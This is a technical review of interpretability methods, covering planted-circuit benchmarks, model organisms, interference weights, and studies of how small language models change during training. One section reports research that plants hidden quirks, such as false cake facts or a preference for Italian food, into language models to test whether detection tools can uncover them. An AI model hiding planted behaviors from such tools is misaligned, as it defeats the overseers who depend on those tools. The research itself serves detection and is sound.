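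Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, repeated the comparison on 15 InterpBench networks and one new one. The table shows median results. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. For precision and recall, each method could choose at most as many connections as the true circuit has. Precision is the share of the chosen connections that were in the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's connections that the method chose.

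| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Even the best methods missed about two fifths of the circuit, despite AUROCs close to 1. AUROC can be this high because circuits are small, with a median of 5.7 percent of the connections. If 15 of 260 connections belong to the circuit, an AUROC of 0.98 means that, on average, about five wrong connections rank above each right one. Precision and recall are therefore more informative for someone who wants to read the circuit.

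The ranking is also unstable. EAP was the worst method in 2024 but came third here. When Tan and colleagues calculated AUROC from ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every possible cutoff, EAP with integrated gradients came first and ACDC fell behind.

InterpBench is less varied than its size suggests. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its networks because they had the same circuits as eight others, and one more because it was defective. Many of the tasks apply a fixed function to each number, such as doubling it or taking its cosine, which a single feed-forward layer can do. Tan and colleagues also tried to add 30 programs using the same training method, but 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behavior. The benchmark may therefore favor mechanisms that are easy to plant.

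Gupta and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that their networks resemble naturally trained ones. For one task, they compared the distributions of weights using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from a naturally trained network was 0.16 for the InterpBench network and 6.87 for the Tracr one. They also ran ACDC at different settings, switched off whatever it rejected and recorded the accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies of naturally trained networks correlated at 0.80 with those of strictly trained networks and at 0.57 with those of Tracr networks.

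These comparisons show a clear improvement on Tracr, but they are weak evidence about how the mechanisms are organized. Shuffling the numbers in a weight matrix would leave their distribution unchanged but destroy whatever the matrix computed. The ACDC comparison is more relevant because it tests how networks respond to the kind of tool that InterpBench evaluates.

### The same behavior planted in different ways

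Researchers also plant behaviors in full language models, called model organisms, and test whether interpretability tools can uncover them. In these tests, the researchers know which behavior they planted but not the mechanism that produces it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the way a behavior is planted affects how easily tools find it.

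Researchers planted three harmless quirks in two models of about one billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military contexts. The three basic methods were training on example conversations, training on documents that imply the quirk, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. They applied each method after the model's normal training, with and without unrelated data mixed in, which made six variants. For a seventh, "integrated" variant, they reran the DPO stage of the model's normal training with the quirk built into some of the data.

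A stronger quirk may be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training to make the variants of each quirk about equally strong. Most of the cake models, for example, stated false facts in roughly 30 percent of responses to relevant prompts. The researchers trained 61 models in all. They also trained 96 "students" on conversations produced by either these models or prompted models. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, the model that produced its conversations.

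One of the four tools they tested was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A second language model, which wasn't told what the quirk was, used the oracle to guess the quirk.

| How the model got its quirk | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Learning from a trained teacher, average | 16.3% |
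| – from a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| – from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| – from a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The other tools' results also varied widely between variants, but the ranking of the training methods changed with the quirk and the base model. Mixing in unrelated data, which should make a quirk harder to find, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it clearly lowered the score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Shuffling the training data mattered much less than the training method, although Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake quirk, which was hard to find anyway.

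A benchmark that plants every behavior in the same way can therefore make a tool look much better or worse than it is. Szablewski and colleagues recommend using several training methods, matching how often the models show the behavior, and including students of DPO-trained teachers, which are difficult cases that take little compute to make. Their results also raise the question of whether InterpBench has this problem, since nearly all its answer keys come from Tracr programs and one kind of training.

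The low scores are harder to interpret. The oracle's inputs were activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, where the mechanism behind it may leave little trace. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks are easier to find after direct training partly because the training text is unnatural, and that students learn the quirk without this signature. They didn't test this explanation, and without a known mechanism to check against, we can't tell whether the activations contained a trace that the oracle missed.

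### A connection that the training data contradict

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic checked parts of a learned mechanism, rather than a planted one, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code. Multiplying its embedding matrix by its output matrix gives a direct connection from every token to every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, there are about 16.8 million connections, but the two matrices contain only about 2.1 million parameters. Training can't set each connection separately, so strengthening a useful one also changes others.

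The strongest of these connections from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set, even though the connection looks like something the model has learned. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights, meaning useless or harmful side effects of squeezing many connections into few dimensions.

They measure how helpful a connection is by the average change in loss when they remove it. For a direct connection of strength w to a token with probability p, the change each time is

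Δloss = ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ʷ)) + (w if that token comes next, otherwise 0)

If w is 3 and p is 0.1 percent, removing the connection raises the loss by about 3 if the next token is the predicted one and lowers it by about 0.001 otherwise. These effects would balance on average if "utions" followed "IN" about once in 3,000 times. Since it never does, the second part of the formula is always zero, and the connection can only increase the loss.

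Turner and colleagues extended the analysis to about 331 million connections through attention and through interpretable features that they extracted from the feed-forward layer. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 48 percent helped on average, 13 percent had no effect and the rest did harm, though many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The total benefit was about 13 times the total harm. A connection's strength did not reliably indicate its usefulness, so a researcher who identifies a circuit by its strongest connections may include some that training never favored.

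Turner and colleagues describe this measure as "close to a ground-truth measure" of a connection's importance. Unlike a planted answer key, it shows whether a connection lowers the loss, but not which algorithm the connection belongs to. It tests connections one at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when several change together. The result also depends on how researchers divide up the network, although this hardly matters for "IN" and "utions", which are both tokens. Its advantage is that the mechanism comes from ordinary training. It can show that a proposed connection is harmful, but it can't confirm that a whole circuit is right.

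### Whether planted mechanisms are too tidy

Planted mechanisms are tidier than learned ones in several ways. Tracr keeps every variable separate, and each InterpBench network does only one task. Strict training also penalizes side effects from spare components, whereas Turner and colleagues found small harmful effects throughout a network that had learned from text. A tool could do well on planted mechanisms because it relies on this tidiness.

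Lindner and colleagues accept much of this. They treat compiled models as a minimum bar, so failing is a reason to distrust a tool, but passing doesn't prove that it works on real models. This is sensible, but even a failure can mislead because, as they acknowledge, a tool might rely on something that only real models have. For example, a method that uses gradients could fail on InterpBench, where gradients are small, and still work on an ordinary model.

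Another reply is to make planted mechanisms messier. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained networks in which several circuits run through the same feed-forward layer, hoping that individual neurons would take part in more than one task, as they often do in language models. Interference could develop inside the shared layer because strict training restricts only whole components. They published the networks before they could check whether any neurons had become shared.

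## Watching small language models learn

When a language model learns from ordinary text, researchers have no written rule for the next word and no planted mechanism to look for, so they measure the model at many checkpoints and look for changes. Many use checkpoints that other groups have published, so they can only see what happened around the steps those groups saved.

### Pythia and other checkpoint suites

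*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was trained twice, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a version of the Pile without near-duplicates. Within each version, every model trained on the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens. A published script recreates the batch for any step, so researchers can look up what text a model trained on between two checkpoints.

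Earlier public suites offered far fewer checkpoints. GPT-Neo had 30 per model, BLOOM had 8 and OPT had 2. Biderman and colleagues used their own checkpoints to find that after step 65,000, nearly halfway through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about terms common in the training text. Smaller models showed little of this effect at any point.

EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, later trained five small sizes with nine more seeds each. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses both Pythia and another suite, Open-GPT2, which has very early checkpoints. The suite in *SwaFlow* (2026) covers flow language models, which learn from text with varying amounts of noise.

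| Suite | Saved states | What else researchers get |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 154 per model, from step 0 | The text and its order; ten seeds for each of five sizes |
| Open-GPT2 | Steps 0, 10, 20, 40 and onward | Five seeds for each of two sizes |
| Pico | 125 per model, every 1,000 steps | Optimizer state, activations and some gradients |
| OLMo-2 | Throughout training on about 4 trillion tokens | Larger models, with up to 13 billion parameters |
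| SwaFlow | 386 in total, 20 or 40 billion tokens apart | The data order, and full states that can continue training |

Studies often use only some of the checkpoints. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses 29 of Pythia's 154. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which tracks the attention heads that help with ambiguous words, uses all 154 for a 14-million-parameter model but 20 for a 410-million-parameter one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares several model suites at intervals of roughly 20 billion tokens, or about 9,500 Pythia steps.

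### Induction heads in language models

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked a sudden improvement in language models' use of context to the formation of induction heads. According to *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), their work places the change about 1 to 2 percent of the way through training in large models.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses two scores based on Olsson's. The in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. It becomes more negative as the model gets better at using earlier tokens. The prefix-matching score measures how strongly a head attends from the second occurrence of a token back to the first, in a sequence of random tokens where one token occurs twice.

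Olsson's team also noticed that this change helps models predict names. A tokenizer might split "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", a sequence that few models would predict. Once a model has induction heads, it predicts the later pieces much better the second time the name appears.

Researchers can use the prefix-matching score only if they already know about induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues wanted a measure that could reveal changes they didn't already know to look for.

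### The local learning coefficient

Some small changes to a network's parameters raise the loss, while others barely affect it. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how freely the parameters can change without raising the loss. A low LLC means they can change very freely, and the model is simpler in this sense.

More exactly, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets very small,

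V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (Some cases need an extra logarithmic factor.)

For example, suppose the loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so halving ε halves the area and λ is 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the area is proportional to √ε. Halving ε then leaves 71 percent of the area, and λ is ½. Each parameter contributes ½ to λ in the first case and ¼ in the second, while a parameter with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. Steepness doesn't affect λ, which is also 1 for 100w₁² + w₂².

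Nobody can calculate these volumes for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues use an estimate:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

To get the average, a program starts from the checkpoint and takes many small, partly random steps. The gradient pulls it toward lower loss, and another term pulls it back toward the checkpoint. The more freely the weights can change without raising the loss, the lower the estimate. In the language-model experiments, nβ is about 21.7, so an average rise in loss of 0.5 would give an estimate of about 11.

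These estimates take a lot of compute. For one run of a model with 3 million parameters, they took about 200 hours on an A100, though a version with fewer samples took about 2 hours per run on Google's TPUs. They also go beyond the theory, which defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss. A model in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimates were stable when the pull toward the starting point was strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining why is an open problem.

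The reason for expecting the LLC to reveal stages comes from Bayesian statistics. After n examples, a solution with loss L and LLC λ has a score of approximately nL + λ ln n, and Bayesian inference favors the solution with the lowest score. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 2.00 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 1.99 and an LLC of 50. Bayesian inference favors the simple solution until n reaches about 43,000, then switches abruptly to the complex one. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy.

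### From pairs of tokens to copying

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on part of the Pile. They plotted the LLC over training, smoothed the curve and marked a stage boundary wherever it leveled off. Then they looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Steps | What developed | Example of a better prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Bigrams: which token usually follows the current one | "ll" after "te" |
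| 900–6,500 | Common n-grams: longer sequences of tokens | "Linux", as "L", "in", "ux" |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token | – |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads, which complete the circuit | "Dursley", after its first appearance |
| After 17,000 | No major change found | – |

By the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible using only the current token. Removing its position embeddings made almost no difference before step 900 but raised the loss afterward, which makes sense because predicting longer sequences depends on the order of the tokens. The heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before this affected the model's predictions.

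Other work supports the general order. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) also reports that, on a synthetic task, a transformer learned common pairs faster than the induction mechanism. Olsson and colleagues had compared finished models of different depths and found that models with no attention layers learn bigrams and one-layer models learn slightly longer patterns. Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer model went through a similar progression in a single run.

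The LLC curves showed the first four stages with all five seeds, but the last stage split further with three of them. The exact boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as level. Hoogland and colleagues also looked for changes only after drawing the boundaries, and with enough measurements, some change would probably turn up in almost any stage. The evidence for the order of learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that these boundaries are especially important.

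The experiments show only that the LLC changed around the same time as the model's structure and behavior. The paper's title says that degeneracy, the freedom that the LLC measures, "drives" development, but Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the relationship is causal. One way to test for a causal link would be to change the LLC directly and see whether the timing of the stages changes.

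### Following a single attention head

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) adapt the local learning coefficient (LLC) to parts of a network. To get an LLC for one attention head, they vary that head's weights and keep all the other weights fixed. They can also calculate the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code.

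The heads' curves were similar at first but diverged during training. A clustering algorithm given only the curves sorted the heads into the same types that the researchers had identified from the heads' behavior. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple procedure, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower values than heads that had memorized many common token sequences.

The two induction heads had almost the same estimated LLC on general text, but one had a much higher estimate on code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. They switched off each head in turn and looked at which predictions worsened most. The examples for this head contained more punctuation and special characters than those for the other. This is better evidence than matching dates, because the measure led to a prediction they could check another way.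 Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than the exact values, since nobody knows the true LLC of a transformer's heads.

### Abilities that appear and then vanish

A model can lose abilities during training even as it improves overall. In the 2026 workshop paper *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories and tested it repeatedly. Scores on most tests of word associations stayed stable, but with all five seeds, scores on three of the eight tests of sentence structure peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell.

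| Test | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| End of sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuation after a modal verb | 87% | 66% |
| Order of adjectives | 89% | 64% |

These drops appear across five seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. It's less clear that the model forgot something useful. A model that has learned more ways to continue a sentence might give the expected answer less often but still predict text better.

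Li and Sreedhar used two more seeds to look for the cause of the drop in the end-of-sentence test. They transferred activity between the peak and final checkpoints, and the results pointed to the first three layers, with effects of 38.3 and 23.3 percentage points. The second effect falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A different attention head was critical with each seed. Switching off some of these heads in the final model improved its performance on one test and worsened it on another, so the heads seem to have changed roles rather than simply getting worse. Li and Sreedhar present this as a hypothesis based on one small model.

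In-context learning can also disappear. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer transformer that sees two handwritten characters with labels and has to label a third, which always belongs to the same class as one of the first two. Each class keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can either copy the label from the matching example or memorize each class's label.

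To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in some test sequences. Early in training the model followed the swapped labels, so it was learning from the context. Later it gave the labels it had memorized, but only if they appeared somewhere in the sequence. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

Singh and colleagues then combined layers from different checkpoints. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, the behavior hardly changed after the initial learning period. When they froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the behavior stayed as it was at that checkpoint. So the first layer was responsible for the switch. Its heads had stopped attending to the previous token and begun attending to their own position, while the induction heads in the second layer remained and were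 used in the new strategy.

A model can also lose an ability only on unusual inputs. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second transformer to infer a linear rule from examples. Late in training, it kept improving on typical examples but got worse on those with unusually large numbers. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses the theory behind the LLC to analyze a related case in which a memorized solution replaces a general one.

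Public checkpoints could easily miss peaks as early as Li and Sreedhar's. If the same peaks occurred at the same steps in other models:

- Pico would miss any that had faded by step 1,000, because Wang and Du list that as its first available checkpoint.
- Pythia has checkpoints at steps 256, 512, 1,000 and 2,000. These would show a broad peak but could miss one that came and went between 512 and 1,000.
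- Open-GPT2 would do slightly better, with checkpoints at steps 200, 400, 800, 1,000 and 2,000.
- A study that reads OLMo-2 every 20 billion tokens would take its first measurement thousands of steps too late.

Steps aren't directly comparable between models, though. Dwyer (2026), in *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics*, trained a small model for nearly 10,000 steps on 20 million tokens, which a Pythia model processes in ten steps. If abilities develop after a certain number of tokens, the same peaks could fall among Pythia's first few checkpoints. Singh and colleagues trained their model on 32 sequences per step, and its two strategies coexisted until about step 625,000. Someone who stopped training early would have concluded that in-context learning was permanent.

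### A claimed phase transition

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report an abrupt change resembling a physical phase transition, such as water boiling, in a character-level Shakespeare model with 3.6 million parameters. They trained the model with five seeds, had it generate 30,000 characters at each checkpoint, and counted a word as correct if it occurs in the training text.

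Several statistics changed around steps 230 to 250, while the loss curves stayed smooth. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked. Hong and Hong relied most on dispersion. To calculate it, they divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct words in each window, and divided the variance of these counts by their mean. They did the same for incorrect words.

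They treat a dispersion of 1 as a sign that words occur independently at random, and a lower value as a sign of structure. During training, the dispersion of correct words fell from about 1, while that of incorrect words rose toward 1. They see this change as evidence that the model reorganized itself.

But the flip follows from how they counted. Every window has 21 words, so one more correct word means one fewer incorrect word. The two counts therefore have the same variance, and the more common kind of word must have the lower dispersion. The curves have to cross when half the words are correct, no matter how gradually the model improves.

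The table shows what happens if every word is correct with the same probability, independently of the others. The last column gives Hong and Hong's other main statistic, the KL divergence from the distribution they expected for random words.

| Share of correct words | Dispersion, correct | Dispersion, incorrect | KL divergence, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
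| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

So the main pattern would appear even if the words had no structure at all beyond a growing share of correct ones.

A steady rise wouldn't explain the brief disturbance that Hong and Hong saw around steps 230 to 250. However, their program always chose the most probable next character, which could turn a small change in the model into a large change in the text. If the probability of "u" after "yo" rises from 49 to 51 percent and "u" becomes the most probable character, the output can go from never containing "you" to containing it every time. Small models also tend to get stuck repeating a phrase when they generate text this way, so 30,000 characters may contain few independent examples.

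Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that pass-or-fail scores can make smooth progress look sudden. Hong and Hong reply that their measures are continuous and all change together. But they calculated dispersion from right-or-wrong labels, and all the measures come from the same generated text, so their changing together adds little evidence. The results from five seeds are good evidence that the change comes at about the same time in each run, but not that it is abrupt. A better test would track, at every step, the probability that each model gives to real words in a fixed text. If that probability also jumped, the claim that the change is abrupt would be much stronger.

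### Coincidence and cause

Dwyer trained a 4.26-million-parameter model on TinyStories with six seeds and measured it at 21 points. Average validation loss fell from 8.36 to 2.80 after 4 million tokens, then rose to 3.90 by the end. The seeds differed very little, so the rise was real, but its cause is unknown. Overfitting, the obvious explanation, would be surprising because TinyStories has far more than 20 million tokens and the run didn't need to repeat any text. The program may have used only part of the dataset, or the training itself may have gone wrong. Dwyer also logged the training loss, which could help distinguish these explanations, but the statistical tests use only measures based on validation loss.

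The date of an event can also be misleading. As He and colleagues point out, a model's answers depend on its internal activity and on its final matrix, which they call the readout. Both change during training. For simple sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet", a probe could identify from Pythia-6.9B's activity at step 512 whether the subject was singular or plural almost every time. The model's choice between "is" and "are" was still no better than chance, so anyone who looked only at its answers would date this knowledge too late.

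In three Pythia models, He and colleagues found that the readout changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600. The learning rate, which rises gradually at the start of training, reached its maximum at step 1,430. One might conclude from this timing that the end of the rise triggered the change, or at least that the two were related.

To test this, they trained four models with 31 million parameters on the same text from the same initial parameters. In one model, the learning rate rose twice as fast, but the readout developed at the usual time. Changing only the readout's learning rate did shift the timing. The readout's features typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, at step 64 with the usual rate and at step 32 with four times the rate. They trained each version only once. The readout also makes up about 42 percent of these models' parameters, compared with about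 10 percent in Pythia-1B, so the effect may differ in larger models.

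## Changing a run and comparing the branches

In He and colleagues' experiment on the readout, the runs differed from the first step. In a branch experiment, the researcher can make the change at any point in training. The researcher restores a checkpoint twice, including the optimizer state, and continues training both copies on the same batches with the same random numbers. One copy is left unchanged as the control, and the researcher changes one thing in the other, such as the learning rate for the next 200 steps. If the replay is exact, any later difference between the copies comes from that change.

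An unrelated change might have had the same effect, though. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start of training can send two copies of an image classifier toward different solutions. So if a researcher doubles the learning rate at step 10 and the induction heads end up in different positions, a tiny random change might have moved them too. To check, the researcher can add a third branch with such a change, or repeat the comparison with several sets of later batches and see how much the effect varies.

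Branching later in training reduces the problem, and so do some training settings. Kwok and colleagues found that their classifiers were more stable with larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate, and less stable with Adam and weight decay, which most small transformers use. The branching design comes from Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, who in 2020 gave the two copies different batches after the split to measure the effect of chance.

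### Supplying part of a circuit during training

A change can also last for the whole run. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, supplied some of a transformer's internal activity throughout training to find out why induction heads form so suddenly. Their model has two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. As in their later study of handwritten characters, it sees two labelled characters and has to label a third. Here, though, the labels change at random between sequences, so the model can't memorize them. At first it gives the two labels in the sequence equal probability, so it is right half the time. Then the loss drops suddenly as induction heads form, and accuracy rises to 99.99 percent. A run takes about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

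The technique, which they call clamping, replaces chosen activations at every training step with values that the researchers specify. The rest of the network learns as usual. A toy model explains why this helps. Suppose a program learns three numbers a, b and c whose product should be 1, with a loss of ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent pushes a upward with a force of

(1 − abc) · bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, the force is about 0.01. So a hardly moves until b and c have grown, and they depend on a in the same way. The loss stays flat for a long time and then drops. If the program holds b and c at 1, the force on a is 0.9 from the start and the loss falls smoothly. (Singh and colleagues use vectors instead of single numbers.)

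A sudden drop in loss may mean that several parts can't learn much until the others have. Singh and colleagues supplied different parts of the induction circuit and checked whether the drop disappeared.

| What they supplied | What the model still had to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a sudden drop |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
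| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | The drop takes a little over a third as long |
| The first-layer step and matching | Copying the label | Smooth, with no plateau |
| Copying | The first-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The first-layer step and copying | Matching | Closer to smooth |

They conclude that three parts interact: a first-layer head that passes information about each token to the next position, the matching that finds the right position, and the copying of the label to the output. Copying affected when the induction heads formed, though many researchers had assumed it was easy. Adding more kinds of character slowed matching but not copying, and adding more labels did the reverse. Both changes delayed the induction heads, and the ordinary loss curve doesn't show which part was responsible.

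Progress measures gave less clear results than clamping. When Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run and supplied each with perfect matching, the loss still dropped suddenly across the checkpoints. The model had learned copying while its matching was still poor, which delayed copying too. Clamping matching during training removes that delay.

Supplying finished weights instead of activations worked less well. A second layer learned much faster with a finished first layer from its own seed than with one from another seed. Networks with different seeds put the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so the second layer has to learn which directions to read from.

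A clamped run differs from the original run. When Singh and colleagues supplied the first layer's output, they kept it separate from the original tokens instead of adding the two, which made the task easier. When they forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, learning was much slower, possibly because some of those heads normally help with copying. The experiments are good evidence about which parts delay each other, but they don't show exactly how long each part needed in the original run.

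Another set of runs used only one second-layer head, with the others switched off from the start. Each head could learn the task alone, though more slowly than the full set. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up training, even though the finished model could do without most of them.

### Whether a checkpoint responds the same way twice

Truong's experiments on modular addition use branches to compare checkpoints. Two checkpoints count as the same training state if they respond alike to the same change in training. This definition is useful only if a single checkpoint responds consistently.

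The program applied a pulse of weight decay, tripling it for 200 steps from a checkpoint and then restoring it. The response is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the pulsed branch's test loss to the control's, measured 500 steps after the checkpoint. For example, a loss of 0.01 in the pulsed branch and 0.02 in the control gives a response of −0.30. Truong repeated each comparison three times, using new batches each time but the same batches for both branches.

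After developing the method on five pairs of runs, Truong fixed it and trained ten new pairs. The runs in a pair had the same seed and differed only in their normal weight decay. The new runs supplied 114 checkpoints, chosen by a fixed rule and recovered by retraining. The reproducibility score compares the variance between checkpoints with the variance between repeats:

ρ = 0.1334 / (0.1334 + 0.00945) ≈ 0.934

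One standard deviation in loss is a factor of about 2.3 between checkpoints and about 1.25 between repeats. A checkpoint's response is therefore a real, measurable property, at least after 500 steps. The score fell to 0.59 after 1,000 steps and 0.53 after 2,000, because the repeats drifted apart faster than the differences between checkpoints grew. Researchers will need more repeats to measure longer-term effects on a model like this.

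Branching takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict from the network itself how it would respond to a change. Truong took fifteen measurements of each checkpoint, which predicted to some extent whether it would respond more or less strongly than its run's average, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 on seeds left out of the fit.

Matching checkpoints was harder across runs, where Truong paired each checkpoint with one from a run with a different seed and weight decay. The measurements had a 16.1 percent advantage over weight norm and loss alone, but it did not hold up against placebo versions that kept the part of the measurements norm and loss could predict. The placebo versions had a median gain of 12.9 percent.

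These two results are compatible because a prediction formula can give most weight to the few measurements that matter, whereas a distance also counts the others. Two checkpoints could be close on fourteen measurements unrelated to the response but far apart on the one related to it.

It is less clear how much the failure shows. Truong added an artificial signal to the measurements to see how strong it had to be for the test to detect it. The test detected it reliably only once it was about 7.7 times as strong as the signal in the real measurements. Truong argues from this that an insensitive test is unlikely to explain the failure. I think the result more naturally suggests the opposite, since the test could easily have missed a signal as weak as the real one.

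 The experiment gives no good reason to use these measurements for matching runs, but they may still contain something useful.

Some differences between states have no effect until later. *Fiber Fingerprints of Hidden Learning-State Dynamics* describes such a case for Adam. Suppose two copies of a network have the same parameters, so no test of their current answers could distinguish them. For one weight, the Adam averages are m = 0.02 and s = 0.0004 in the first copy and m = 0.01 and s = 0.0001 in the second. The ratio m / √s, which sets the size of the update, is 1 in both. If the next gradient is 0.1 in both copies, the ratio becomes 1.38 in the first and 1.81 in the second.

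### Pauses, transplanted updates and rollbacks

Wang tried a wider range of changes on the thirteen nanoGPT runs. The experiments differ a lot in how much they can show.

In three tests, with predictions recorded in advance, Wang paused updates to the parameters or the optimizer. The capability under study formed 1,800, 800 and 1,100 steps late. Changing the gradient-clipping limit did not cause the same delays. This supports the modest claim that capabilities depend on the updates that take place. But a model that stops updating for 1,000 steps should be about 1,000 steps late, and the paper doesn't give the length of the pauses, so we can't tell whether they did more than postpone training.

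Wang next transplanted updates between runs, matching states from different runs and giving each one its own next update, the other's update, or none. The same update had different effects on different states, as one would expect of any nonlinear network. For example, if a model's output is w₁w₂, raising w₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 when w₂ is 1 and by 0.5 when w₂ is 5. If the runs began with different initial parameters, an update from one may also be ill-suited to another, just as Singh and colleagues' second layers worked poorly with a first layer from a different seed.

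For the rollbacks, Wang took the checkpoint at which a capability had formed in each of the thirteen runs and replaced each of four components in turn with its version from just before the capability formed. Accuracy fell in all 52 cases, and putting the newer version back restored the original logits exactly. So the capability depended on recent changes in every component, or at least on the components fitting together, since an older component might lower accuracy simply because the rest of the network has changed. Comparing each rollback with a random change of the same size could separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such comparison and doesn't say how far accuracy fell.

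Wang also emphasizes that the effect of switching off two components together never equaled the sum of their separate effects in any of the 138 comparisons at each checkpoint. But exact additivity would be a remarkable coincidence in a nonlinear network. For example, if an output is the product of two components, switching off either one removes all of it, and switching off both removes no more. The size of the departure from additivity would be more informative than its existence.

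Across 72 updates and 23 groups of answers, the most important component changed in about 14 percent of cases. Larger updates went with larger shifts in the components' importance (correlation 0.88). The average shift was about six times as large when the model's accuracy changed as when it didn't.

Wang concludes from these experiments that inference is "a frozen projection of training–learning dynamics", which means that a trained model uses what it learned in training, and uses different parts for different inputs. Few researchers would dispute that. Wang found the same relations in three image classifiers and three image-generating diffusion models, but nearly any nonlinear network would probably show them, so this adds little specific support for the theory.

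### Predicting which answers an update will change

Wang's main quantitative result is a formula for whether an update will change an answer. It starts from the margin g, the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a competing token. The model answers correctly when the margin is positive against every competitor. If Δθ is the update to the parameters, the predicted new margin is

ĝ = g + Dg[Δθ] + ½ D²g[Δθ, Δθ]

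The second term is the change that the margin's current slope would produce, and the third corrects for curvature. For a small case, suppose the margin depends on a single parameter w and equals 1 − w³. At w = 0.5 the margin is 0.875, its slope is −0.75 and its second derivative is −3. For an update of +0.6, the formula gives

0.875 − 0.75 × 0.6 − ½ × 3 × 0.6² = −0.115

It correctly predicts that the answer will become wrong. The table compares it with the actual margin for three updates.

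| Update to w | Slope only | Slope and curvature | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | 0.650 | 0.515 | 0.488 |
| +0.55 | 0.463 | 0.009 | −0.158 |
| +0.60 | 0.425 | −0.115 | −0.331 |

With curvature included, the formula gets the first and third answers right and the second wrong. Even in the third case its margin is off by 0.216, but the answer is right because it depends only on the margin's sign.

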